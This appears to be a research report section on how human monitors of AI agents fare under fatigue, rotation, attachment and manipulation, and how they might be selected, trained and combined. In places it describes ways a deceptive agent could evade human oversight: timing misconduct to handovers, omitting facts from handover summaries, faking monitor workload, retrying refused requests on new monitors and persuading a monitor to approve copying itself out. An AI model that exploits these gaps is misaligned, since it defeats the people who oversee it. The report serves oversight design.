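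*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no decline in X-ray baggage screeners' performance over 60 minutes in a simulation, with or without breaks. Buser (2023) gives the details in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. The 71 professional screeners each took two one-hour tests, several weeks apart. One group had a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Threats appeared in one bag in eight in one test and in half the bags in the other.

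Breaks had no measurable effect on hits, false alarms or discrimination. Screeners' criterion for reporting a threat shifted after the first 20 minutes, becoming stricter when threats were rarer and more lenient when they were common. They seem to have been adjusting to how often threats appeared rather than getting tired. People who worked without breaks reported more distress, which could matter over months of work even if it doesn't affect performance within one session.

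Staying alert was easier in the test than in real screening, because even one threat in eight bags is far more than an airport sees. Missing a threat in the test also put nobody in danger. Buser and colleagues therefore ran an 18-week field study at an international airport. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or about 20 minutes, and compared how many planted threat images each group caught.

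| | Up to 60 minutes | About 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners in the analysis | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Planted threats detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |

The detection rates are almost identical, but there were so few screeners that, by a rough calculation, the true difference could be as large as about 4 percentage points in either direction. The longer sessions averaged only 35 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about a full hour. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, which may have removed some of the worst performance. On average, they said in a survey that screening became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the ideal session was about 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other studies confirm the results.

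The best support for a limit of about 20 minutes comes from data on busy periods. Buser and colleagues describe an airport study by Meuter and Lacherez in which detection stayed steady when screeners reviewed fewer than about 5.4 images a minute. Above that rate, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, though Buser's thesis gives the drop as only 2 percentage points. The longer sessions in the 2023 field study also showed a decline only when the workload was high. A limit based on workload would fit this evidence better than one based on time alone.

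The timing of breaks may matter less than having them. In an experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, novices did equally well over an hour of simulated screening whether they took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, five-minute breaks every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they liked. But people who monitor an AI and choose their own breaks may not notice that they need one when they are absorbed in a conversation with a persuasive system.

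### Reversing the order of mammograms

When two people review the same cases, having them work in different orders might reduce the effects of fatigue without taking extra time. Two experts read each woman's mammograms in the English screening programme. If both read a batch in the same order and get worse towards the end, two tired experts read the last mammograms. If one reads the batch backwards, each expert reads early the cases that the other reads late.

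Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether changing the order in which experts read screening batches improves cancer detection, in a randomised trial published in 2016. The year-long trial involved 46 screening centres, about 1.2 million women and 360 experts. The second expert read each batch in the opposite order to the first in the intervention group, and in the same order in the control group. Reversing the order didn't improve cancer detection.

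The most likely reason is that there was little decline to counteract. Half of the batches contained 35 cases or fewer, and reading 35 cases at the average speed would take about 40 minutes. The later analysis of the same data found no significant fall in cancer detection over as many as 200 cases.

The trial was also a weak test for longer sessions. Many experts read several batches in a row, and reversing a batch of 35 moves each case by at most 34 places. An expert who was already tired by the start of the fifth batch would have been tired throughout it, whatever the order. Most centres also let the second expert see the first one's decision, which could have hidden some of the benefit of a fresh reader. The null result is a good reason not to reverse short batches of mammograms, but reversing the order could still help with transcripts if detection falls steeply within a batch.

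### The costs of changing over

Rotation takes time and can lose information. A new monitor may not know about an earlier action that makes the agent's next request dangerous. The previous monitor can mention that action, but may have forgotten it or never thought it important. They may also pass on a false impression that the agent has behaved well. If the agent writes the handover summary, a deceptive agent can choose what to leave out. Finished transcripts are easier to divide between people, because one person can review a whole conversation.

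Even people returning to their own work take time to regain their speed. The English mammography experts took an average of 74 seconds per case at the start of a session, 64 seconds by the 20th case and 61 by the 100th. Compared with their speed by the 100th case, restarting added roughly three minutes over the first 20 cases, along with the additional false alarms. The experts may have spent some of that time on useful, careful reading. The screeners in the 2020 simulation also became slightly better at telling threats from harmless bags after the first 20 minutes, though they may just have been getting used to the test.

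Some airports have moved X-ray screening into quiet rooms away from the checkpoint, and Buser notes that screeners lose time going back and forth. The security research group CASRA (2018) reported that the distance makes rotation harder and that airports can struggle to comply with the strict ten-minute break. An organisation whose AI monitors have no other work nearby could have the same problem.

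### When more rotation stops paying

Consider an invented example, with real cases arriving evenly and every new monitor fully rested. A monitor's hit rate falls in a straight line from 60% to 40% over an hour. Each time someone else takes over, their hit rate is 30% for five minutes while they catch up, then jumps to 60% and falls at the same speed as before.

Without rotation, the average hit rate is 50%. If a second monitor takes over after 30 minutes, the first averages 55%. The second averages about 51.5%, with five minutes at 30% and then 25 minutes falling from 60% to about 51.7%. The average for the hour is therefore about 53.3%.

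| Change of monitor | Handovers in the hour | Minutes at 30% | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Every 30 minutes | 1 | 5 | 53.3% |
| Every 20 minutes | 2 | 10 | 52.6% |
| Every 15 minutes | 3 | 15 | 51.0% |
| Every 12 minutes | 4 | 20 | 49.1% |

A single change is best. Changing every 15 minutes is only slightly better than not changing at all, and changing every 12 minutes is worse. Even the best schedule increases detection by only about three real cases in every 100, and it needs a second monitor.

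In a much longer watch, nearly every stretch starts with a handover. The best time between changes is then:

T = √(h² + 2hL/s)

In this formula, h is the length of the handover in minutes, L is how far the hit rate during the handover falls below its fresh level, and s is how fast the hit rate then declines. In the example, L is 30 percentage points and s is a third of a point per minute, so the best interval, T, is about 30 minutes. If a handover took only one minute, T would be about 13 minutes. If it took five minutes but the hit rate declined half as fast, T would be about 43 minutes.

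To choose a sensible schedule, an organisation therefore has to measure how much detection declines during a shift and how much each handover worsens it. If detection doesn't decline, as in the screening simulation, every handover makes performance worse.

Someone also needs to cover each break if the agent keeps working. If the monitor in the example took ten minutes off after every 20 minutes and nobody replaced them, the average hit rate would fall to about 38%, even if each break restored them completely. Pausing the agent would avoid this loss but slow the work down. If the schedule were predictable, an agent that knew when the handovers happened could save its worst behaviour for the five minutes when detection is lowest. Monitors would then catch that behaviour less often than the average hit rate suggests.

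### Sending people less work when they are tired

A program could estimate how tired a monitor is and use that to decide which cases to send them, instead of following a fixed schedule. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, called FALCON. It builds on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to classify itself and which to leave to a person. FALCON also counts how many cases the person has already handled, and it can withhold a difficult case if they are likely to be too tired to judge it well.

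In tests with a simulated person, FALCON did better than methods that assume people's performance stays constant, when both gave the person the same share of the work. The researchers assumed that accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one of their examples, it starts at 90%, reaches 100% and then declines towards 70%. The simulation produced errors by replacing the correct label with a random wrong one at the rate set by the curve.

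These results show that a program can use a fatigue curve if one exists. They don't show that real monitors follow one, and the English mammography experts became more accurate overall. A simulated person who makes random errors also behaves differently from a monitor whose criterion becomes stricter. FALCON can't help schedule breaks within a session, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that people recover only between sessions.

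Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating a person's workload from their surroundings. Their example is a submarine crew member who has to review AI-generated cybersecurity alerts alongside other duties. A program would treat the workload as high if, for instance, the submarine was tracking more than 15 other vessels or had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It would then hold back low-value alerts and show only the riskiest step of the AI system's reasoning.

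As safeguards, the proposed program would keep every hidden alert for later inspection and occasionally have the crew member review cases it would otherwise have handled. Conklin and colleagues also leave out some possible signs of workload, such as how often the display changes, because an attacker could influence them. The same concern applies to an AI agent that could make its human monitor look busy. However, they haven't tested the program, and they describe their central claim, that the signals it uses predict worse human review, as a hypothesis.

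Both methods give more decisions to an AI system when the person is tired. That may be reasonable for sorting images or routine alerts, but it is riskier when the person's job is to catch deception, because the AI system taking over might have similar weaknesses, or the system under review might be able to influence it.

### What has been tested on people overseeing AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people overseeing AI agents take enforced breaks, move between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and divide long or high-stakes work into shifts. They argue that these measures keep working when a person's judgement gets worse, because they don't depend on how well that person is judging at the time. This is a good argument for scheduling some breaks in advance, but they didn't test it. They cite Helton and Russell's laboratory experiments to support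 breaks, and US limits on flight crews' working hours to support shifts.

The experiments on people overseeing chatbots and coding agents didn't compare break schedules. The closest evidence on reducing workload is Yan's short experiment with the errand-running assistant, in which showing people fewer requests didn't make them more careful.

A direct test could build on Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which refusals fell from about 17% to 5% over a session. Researchers could have everyone approve 50 harmless requests, then randomly assign them to rest, do a different task or carry on before showing them a dangerous command. With about 105 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a full recovery from 5% to 17%.

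## Replacing the person who watches a given system

Staff rotation replaces the person who watches a given system, so familiarity, attachment and gradual persuasion have less time to build up. These can develop even in a well-rested monitor, and task rotation doesn't address them if the monitor returns to the same chatbot after every break. The case for staff rotation depends on whether influence grows with repeated contact, and most of the evidence on that comes from people who use chatbots rather than oversee them.

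### Four weeks with the same chatbot

The most useful study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to create versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each person to a version and to either personal topics or debates about British policy.

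People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank over the month, from 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Yet people grew more attached. The sadness they felt when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. For 23% of participants, attachment grew while liking fell, so an employer couldn't rule out attachment by asking monitors whether they still enjoyed working with a system.

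After four weeks of repeated contact, people who had used the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious than people who had used the cold ones. After a single conversation, the difference was less than 1 point and could have been due to chance.

None of this shows that people became easier to steer. The closest measure of that was reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. After one week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and after four weeks they scored 10.1 points higher. A monitor's work is more like the policy debates, so the results from personal conversations probably overstate how much a monitor would come to rely on a system.

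Other studies have found mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people who had seven short chats with a chatbot over three weeks became less attracted to it and less willing to confide in it. The experiment took place in 2021, when chatbots were much less capable. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), attachment rose more among active users than in the comparison group, but self-reported dependency didn't rise significantly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and found that heavier daily users were more emotionally dependent. They didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, though, so dependence may have caused the heavy use.

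### Beliefs that escalate within one conversation

Influence can also build up within a single long conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values.

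Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, the person usually looked for confirmation, got it from Claude and built on it. The problem mostly got worse as these conversations went on, but when people handed over moral judgements or decisions, it more often stayed at the same level.

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the same person became easier to influence from one week to the next. They found that all three problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate. But the people giving ratings may have changed over that year, so the increase doesn't show that individuals became easier to influence.

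Monitors probably face less of this than the average user. Moderate or severe potential for it appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software development. Influenced people often didn't know they had been influenced, which is worrying for oversight. Most of those who had visibly acted on a false belief still held it, and users rated conversations with a potential to distort beliefs more favourably than average. A monitor who didn't notice the influence would have no reason to ask for a replacement, so the employer would have to schedule one.

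### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of an employee convinced by a system dates from 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, had started talking with the company's chatbot LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient and invited a lawyer to represent it. Google examined his evidence, rejected his conclusion and put him on leave. He made his claims public in the *Washington Post* in June, and Google fired him in July for breaking its employment and data security policies.

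The case shows that a tester can become a system's advocate, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because nobody showed that LaMDA aimed to win Lemoine over. In the transcript he published, Lemoine raised the subject himself, telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. That looks like the pattern in the Claude conversations, where the person seeks confirmation and gets it.

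The Lemoine case is also weak evidence that months of contact caused his belief. Lemoine told the *Post* that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, so his existing beliefs may have mattered more than his time with LaMDA. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who made such claims. If Lemoine was already unusually open to the idea, rotation would have reduced his time with LaMDA but also exposed more people to it, one of whom might have been equally open to the idea.

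### One permanent monitor or ten in turn

Suppose that each person has a 5% chance of being persuadable by a particular system, and that a persuadable person gives way from the first session. With one permanent monitor, the risk is 5%. With ten monitors in turn, the chance that at least one is persuadable is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Rotation leaves the expected share of sessions affected at 5%, but it replaces a small chance that every session is affected with a much larger chance that about a tenth of them are.

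Rotation lowers the expected share only if influence accumulates with exposure. In a second invented example, 5% of people are again persuadable, but their chance of giving way is zero in the first session and rises by two percentage points each session, reaching 100% after 50 sessions. The table compares the two examples over 100 sessions.

| | One monitor for all 100 sessions | Ten monitors for 10 sessions each |
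|---|---|---|
| **Influence works at once** | | |
| Expected share of sessions affected | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one session is affected | 5% | 40% |
| **Influence builds up** | | |
| Expected share of sessions affected | 3.7% | 0.45% |
| Chance that at least one session is affected | 5% | 27% |

When a system's influence on the person watching it builds up over time, rotation cuts the expected share by about seven-eighths. But it also raises the chance of at least one successful manipulation from 5% to 27%, because ten people each spend some time exposed to a small risk.

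Rotation therefore suits work in which each failure does limited, separate harm, such as reading customer transcripts for flattery. It is harmful where one successful manipulation is enough, for example if a single approval would let an agent copy itself to an outside server. Rotation would reduce that risk only if monitors left before the system could influence them. If nobody gave way before the twentieth session, limiting each monitor to ten sessions would be completely safe. But one conversation with a chatbot can be enough to steer many people, so relying on a safe period would be unwise.

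These calculations assume that one person's susceptibility is independent of another's. If an argument would convince either everybody or nobody, ten monitors carry the same risk as one. The calculations also leave out the possibility that an agent remembers a refusal and tries the same request on the next monitor. A list of refused requests, kept where the agent can't edit it, would make that harder.

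### Bribing a stranger

Governments rotate officials for a similar reason, to stop them from forming relationships with people who might bribe them. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested this with a laboratory game. An earlier version of the paper, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), describes the game in detail.

Each session had 18 participants, mostly students, half playing firms and half playing officials. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, and the official received three times any amount they accepted. Accepting also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose their earnings. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid each player 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. If the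 game had only one round, a selfish official would never choose the corrupt option, since the firm would already have paid any bribe. The instructions didn't mention bribery.

Some participants kept the same partner throughout, while the others got a randomly chosen partner every round and didn't know who it was.

| | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
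| Rounds in which the official chose the corrupt option | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Bribes fell by 44% and corrupt decisions by 67%. Officials with changing partners were also less likely to return the favour when they got an offer, so smaller bribes don't explain the whole drop in corrupt decisions. Both differences in the table were statistically significant, although there were only 18 fixed pairs and nine independent groups of rotating players. The data on fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same game.

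In later experiments, rotation reduced corruption more consistently among officials than among firms. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favours less often to strangers, and that German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes. In Špalek (2020), rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

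An AI agent could do something like a favour for a monitor who approves quickly, perhaps by making the day's work go smoothly. If the monitor approves quickly because they expect more favours, rotation should help. But Abbink made both sides strangers to each other, whereas replacing a monitor leaves the same system in place. That system may keep notes, or developers may have trained it on thousands of other people's reactions. A convincing argument also works on someone who never expects to meet the system again, so these experiments provide little evidence about persuasion.

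### Changing the audit partner

Auditing provides evidence from real workplaces. An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads the check of a company's accounts. Regulators worry that a partner who stays too long will become too close to the client. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US rules have required a new lead partner every five years, and the old one must wait five years before returning.

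The measured benefits of rotating audit partners are small. Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014 in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. On average, they found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved it. According to the trade publication CFO Dive, the data covered 2,385 mandatory rotations at 3,300 companies. Companies announced corrections to their published accounts more often in the two years after a rotation, but the accounts didn't become less accurate. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' mistakes, which would be a modest benefit.

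Some studies suggest that rotation makes audits worse for a while. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, found limited evidence that accounts were more likely to contain a serious misstatement after a mandatory change of partner, particularly when the audit firm was fairly new to the client. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* reports lower reporting quality in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two.

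A plausible reason is that the firm loses the departing partner's knowledge of the client. *Costs of Mandatory Periodic Audit Partner Rotation* finds that rotation still affects fees and delays even when a firm has been through earlier rotations with the same client, so the firm's experience doesn't fully replace what the departing partner knew. Gipper and colleagues found that audits took more hours after a rotation, and that the change was more disruptive when several team members were new at once.

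Familiarity could still be harmful despite these results. The partners studied usually had to leave after five years, so the data don't cover what would happen after fifteen. Researchers also judge audit quality largely by errors discovered later, so undetected errors can go uncounted. But the studies give reason not to assume that a new person will do better simply by being new.

### What a newcomer doesn't know

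A new monitor doesn't know the system's normal behaviour. If an agent usually reads the customer database on Monday mornings, someone who has watched it for months may be surprised by a request on Thursday night, but a newcomer won't know it's unusual. Learning what is normal takes longer than catching up on the current task at a handover.

An organisation could use planted test items to find out whether a reviewer's familiarity with a system helps or hurts detection. Too much trust in the system should make reviewers need more evidence before they flag something (a stricter criterion), while not knowing what is normal for it should make them worse at telling manipulation from ordinary behaviour (poorer discrimination). Rotation makes oversight worse if newcomers' poorer discrimination does more damage than their predecessors' stricter criterion.

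Developers update some models often, so a monitor who is sure they know a system may be remembering an older version. Moving a monitor to a different deployment of the same model may do little to limit the model's influence on them, because its manner and arguments will be much the same. Monitors may also use that model at home. A third of the British adults in the study by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year.

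No published trial seems to have tested staff rotation in AI oversight. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation mainly to protect attention. In the four-week chatbot study, participants kept the same version throughout, so the study can't show whether switching versions would have prevented attachment.

Making the system less personable might be cheaper than replacing the monitor. In that study, people were about 6 points sadder at the end of conversations with the warm versions than with the cold ones. A colder system would reduce attachment but not remove it, since sadness also rose over the month with the cold versions, and people gradually found them more engaging.

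An organisation that rotates its monitors can keep some of their knowledge by having the old and new monitors work together for a while. Audit firms do this before a change of partner, a practice Gipper and colleagues call "shadowing". With AI systems, though, a monitor whom the system has already persuaded to trust it may pass that trust on to the newcomer.

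## Selecting, training and combining monitors

Replacing a monitor helps only if the replacement can do the job about as well. Screening means choosing monitors by tests, background or skill, and it can help more when people's ability at the task varies more. People seem to differ very little in how well they judge lies, but they differ much more in how well they find faults in code or weapons in luggage.

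### Whether some people are better at catching lies

Bond and DePaulo, who had put average accuracy at 54%, later studied how much individual judges differ. Raw test scores exaggerate the differences, because equally able people get different scores by luck. Someone who guesses on 20 statements has about a 13% chance of getting 13 or more right. Bond and DePaulo's *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008) analysed 247 samples and removed the spread that luck would produce. The remaining standard deviation in the share of lies detected was less than one percentage point, and the best judges scored no higher than luck would produce among equally able people.

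People differed more in how readily they believed others than in how well they detected lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that whether judges called someone a liar also depended heavily on how credible that person seemed, whether or not they were honest. If the same holds for chatbots, which nobody has shown, the choice of system would affect detection more than the choice of monitor.

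Professional experience doesn't seem to improve accuracy. A meta-analysis of 108 studies with 16,537 participants found no significant link between participants' accuracy and their confidence, age, experience, education or gender. Police officers, judges and psychologists did no better than students.

### The dispute over "wizards"

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman disagreed, reporting in 2004 that they had found 29 "wizards" who were exceptionally good at detecting deception. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"* (2007) that chance could explain the wizards' scores.

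Suppose 10,000 people take a ten-question test and each has a 54% chance of getting any question right. About 200 of them will get at least nine right. If those 200 take another such test, about 18 will get at least eight right. Those 18 would look like experts, even though all 10,000 people have the same ability.

O'Sullivan answered that the critics had misrepresented the selection procedure and ignored one class of experts. The dispute then extended to older data when Charles Bond criticised two earlier publications on lie detection. Ekman and O'Sullivan responded in *Scoring and reporting* (2008) that his claims rested mainly on a distorted reading of a manuscript they had never managed to publish.

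Retesting the high scorers is a better way to settle the question. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in the first assessment and about 90% accurate in the second. By contrast, Science News' *Deception Detection* describes a study in which Aldert Vrij gave 35 police officers four tests based on interviews. The officers were right 70% of the time, but none was consistently good or bad.

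A few people may therefore have a real talent for detecting deception, but an employer would have to test many candidates more than once to find them. That talent also might not transfer to reading chatbot transcripts, which lack the nonverbal cues that Gary Bond's two experts relied on.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested whether people fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give off few useful ones. They found that people rarely relied on the wrong signs, and that the main limit was how similarly liars and truth-tellers behave. This may explain why judges differ so little, since even a talented judge has little evidence with which to outperform others.

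### Who catches an AI system's mistakes

Errors in code leave more to find. Among the people checking a coding agent's work for Dissanayake and colleagues, those with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects:

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The least and most skilled groups are tiny. Beginners fixed 2 of 12 defects and advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.01 to 0.60, so skill could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

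Experience with AI agents had no detectable link to success. People who often handed multistep tasks to an agent were neither more thorough nor better at fixing defects, so an employer shouldn't assume that a heavy user of coding agents will be good at overseeing them.

Asking candidates how careful they are wouldn't help much. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual on a task, they had generally spent longer on it and were more likely to fix the defect. But people who rated themselves as more thorough overall hadn't checked more than others. Self-rated Python skill may have been more useful because it referred to something concrete, such as being able to write complex programs.

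The evidence on manipulation is weaker. In the trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, scores on a misinformation test correlated only weakly with flagging (0.19) and had no detectable correlation with compliance. Trust in AI correlated weakly with compliance (0.22). Participants answered both questionnaires after the conversations, so the answers might predict even less if an employer collected them beforehand.

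A quiz game produced similarly discouraging results. Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024), in *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, let players ask for hints written by Llama-2-70B, an older open model from Meta. Players knew that some hints could be misleading, but not that about three in eight were. They still followed misleading hints to the wrong answer in 459 of 1,373 cases (33%).

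Age, gender and education didn't predict who resisted misleading hints. Visitors to a machine-learning conference weren't significantly better at it than players at another event, most of whom were high school students. Only 48 of the 314 games took place at the conference, though, so a moderate advantage is still possible. The only reliable predictor was the share of truthful hints a player had received earlier in the game. Players who had received a larger share were worse at rejecting misleading ones.

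The game is an imperfect test of detection, because a player who already knew the answer could reject a bad hint without finding it suspicious. But domain knowledge protects people in the same way outside the game. An accountant may reject a chatbot's false claim about tax because they know it is wrong, without suspecting manipulation.

### How much selection can gain

X-ray screening shows that selection tests can work. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people took short tests and then searched for rare targets. Visual memory, vigilance, control of attention, introversion and skill at searching for common targets together accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy (a correlation of at least 0.7). The researchers fitted this combination to the same 141 people, so it would probably predict accuracy a little less well for new candidates.

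Airports have also used a test to select screeners. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger developed the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, which measures how well applicants recognise guns and knives that are rotated, partly covered or packed in a cluttered bag. Screeners hired with the test later performed better than those hired without it.

The benefit of selection can be estimated with a formula from personnel psychology:

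gain = i × ρ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's true ability, and ρ is the correlation between the selection test and that ability. The value i is how many standard deviations above average the chosen people score on the test. It is about 1.75 when an employer takes the top tenth of candidates and about 0.8 when they take the top half.

For lie detection, Bond and DePaulo's later analysis puts σ below one percentage point. For silent code defects, 36 participants had two defects each, and the numbers who fixed both, one or neither suggest a σ of about 15 points, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. The figures in the table are for an employer who selects the top tenth of candidates.

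| Task | σ | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching people's lies | 1 point at most | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Fixing silent code defects | about 15 points | 13 points | 26 points |

Even a perfect screening test would barely improve lie detection. A fairly ordinary test could raise the share of code defects fixed from 39% to about 52%, but the gain would be only about 6 percentage points if the employer had to accept half of the candidates.

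The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much screening with the two questionnaires from the trip-planning experiment could help. Choosing the tenth of people who are best at recognising misinformation would raise the average flagging rate from about 6% to 11%. Choosing the tenth who trust AI least would lower compliance by about 8 points, less than half the effect of the dismissible warnings. But people who distrust AI may also reject its good suggestions, and no figure was reported for how often they did.

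A selection test should therefore include harmless cases. People differ more in their readiness to suspect a lie than in their ability to detect one, so a test that counts only the lies caught could select the most suspicious candidates. The cases should also come from the work. A candidate for reviewing financial advice could read a mix of sound and slanted advice, and the employer could calculate d′ from the results.

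### What training improves

Training people to detect lies raises their scores somewhat. Driskell (2012) combined 16 studies in *Effectiveness of Deception Detection Training* and found a moderate improvement in accuracy. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that trained people scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than untrained people.

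Researchers have to measure accuracy on lies and truths separately to learn whether training makes people better at telling them apart or only more suspicious. Eleven of the 30 studies allowed this. In those studies, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and left accuracy on truths almost unchanged (0.06).

Suppose judges catch 47% of lies and recognise 61% of truths before training, and catch 57% of lies after it. If training only made them more suspicious, they would now recognise just 51% of truths. If they still recognise 61%, their d′ has risen from about 0.20 to 0.46, which is still poor. The results from the 11 studies look more like the second case, so training seems to improve discrimination a little, although people also flag more readily.

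Not all training has this effect. In *"He's Guilty!"* (2002), Meissner and Kassin found that training and experience made people more likely to judge a suspect deceptive, without making them more accurate. Hauch and colleagues also found that teaching people to examine what someone said worked better than teaching them to watch expressions and gestures, or telling them whether their answers were right. Training that taught signs of honesty improved accuracy only on truths.

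The advantage of verbal training is mildly encouraging for people who read AI transcripts, which contain only text. But the verbal signs of human lying, such as missing sensory detail, may not help them detect lies from a chatbot, which can easily invent such details.

Research on misinformation comes closer to manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which showing people manipulation tactics in advance helped them tell reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which this kind of training helped people identify emotional manipulation, but helped them judge what was true only when researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Nearly all of this research used static material such as social media posts. In the trip-planning experiment, a briefing on the tactics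 produced no clear improvement.

People who review code or other expert work may benefit more from training in that work than from training in deception, because an experienced programmer is more likely to know where code tends to fail.

Gaube and colleagues warn that people practise less when they rely on AI, and may lose the skill they need to oversee it. They cite a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but it is still a reason to have monitors do some of the work unaided and to retest them periodically.

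### Adding a second or third reviewer

If no single monitor is good enough, an organisation can have several people check the same cases. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If three people checked each command independently and any one of them could stop it, together they would catch:

1 − (1 − 0.136)³ ≈ 35%

This is a large improvement but still a poor result. Reaching 90% would take 16 people.

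False alarms add up in the same way. Anthropic's test didn't measure them, but suppose each person wrongly refuses 1% of harmless commands. Three people together would then refuse about 3%. A single person who refused more readily, and so also refused 3% of harmless commands, would catch about 26% of dangerous ones. Roughly half of the benefit of three reviewers could therefore come from persuading one reviewer to do this, which is much cheaper than adding two more.

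Under good conditions, a second reviewer can catch manipulation that the first misses. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that the two expert readers of the trip-planning transcripts both caught the same 40 manipulative turns, and each caught five that the other missed, for a total of 50. Their overall rate of agreement implies that their false alarms also fell on different turns.

| Rule for flagging a turn | Manipulative turns flagged (of 51) | Neutral turns flagged (of 99) |
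|---|---|---|
| One reader flags it | 45 | 2 |
| Either reader flags it | 50 | 4 |
| Both readers flag it | 40 | 0 |

When a miss would be very harmful, it makes sense to flag a turn if either reader objects. Requiring both to object works better when a false accusation would be worse than a miss, or when real cases are so rare that false alarms would overwhelm investigators. A third person could also settle disagreements.

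### When reviewers miss the same cases

The 35% figure assumes that people miss cases independently of one another. Usually they don't, because some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose that 80% of dangerous commands look harmless to everybody, and that each person catches 68% of the rest. Each person still catches 13.6% overall, but three people together catch only about 19%, and adding more people can never raise that above 20%.

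In the programming experiment, participants caught the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts and the timetable error in 1 of 12. At those rates, if two people checked independently, at least one would find the refund error 94% of the time, but the timetable error only 16% of the time. Adding the second reviewer would therefore help most with the error that people already tended to catch.

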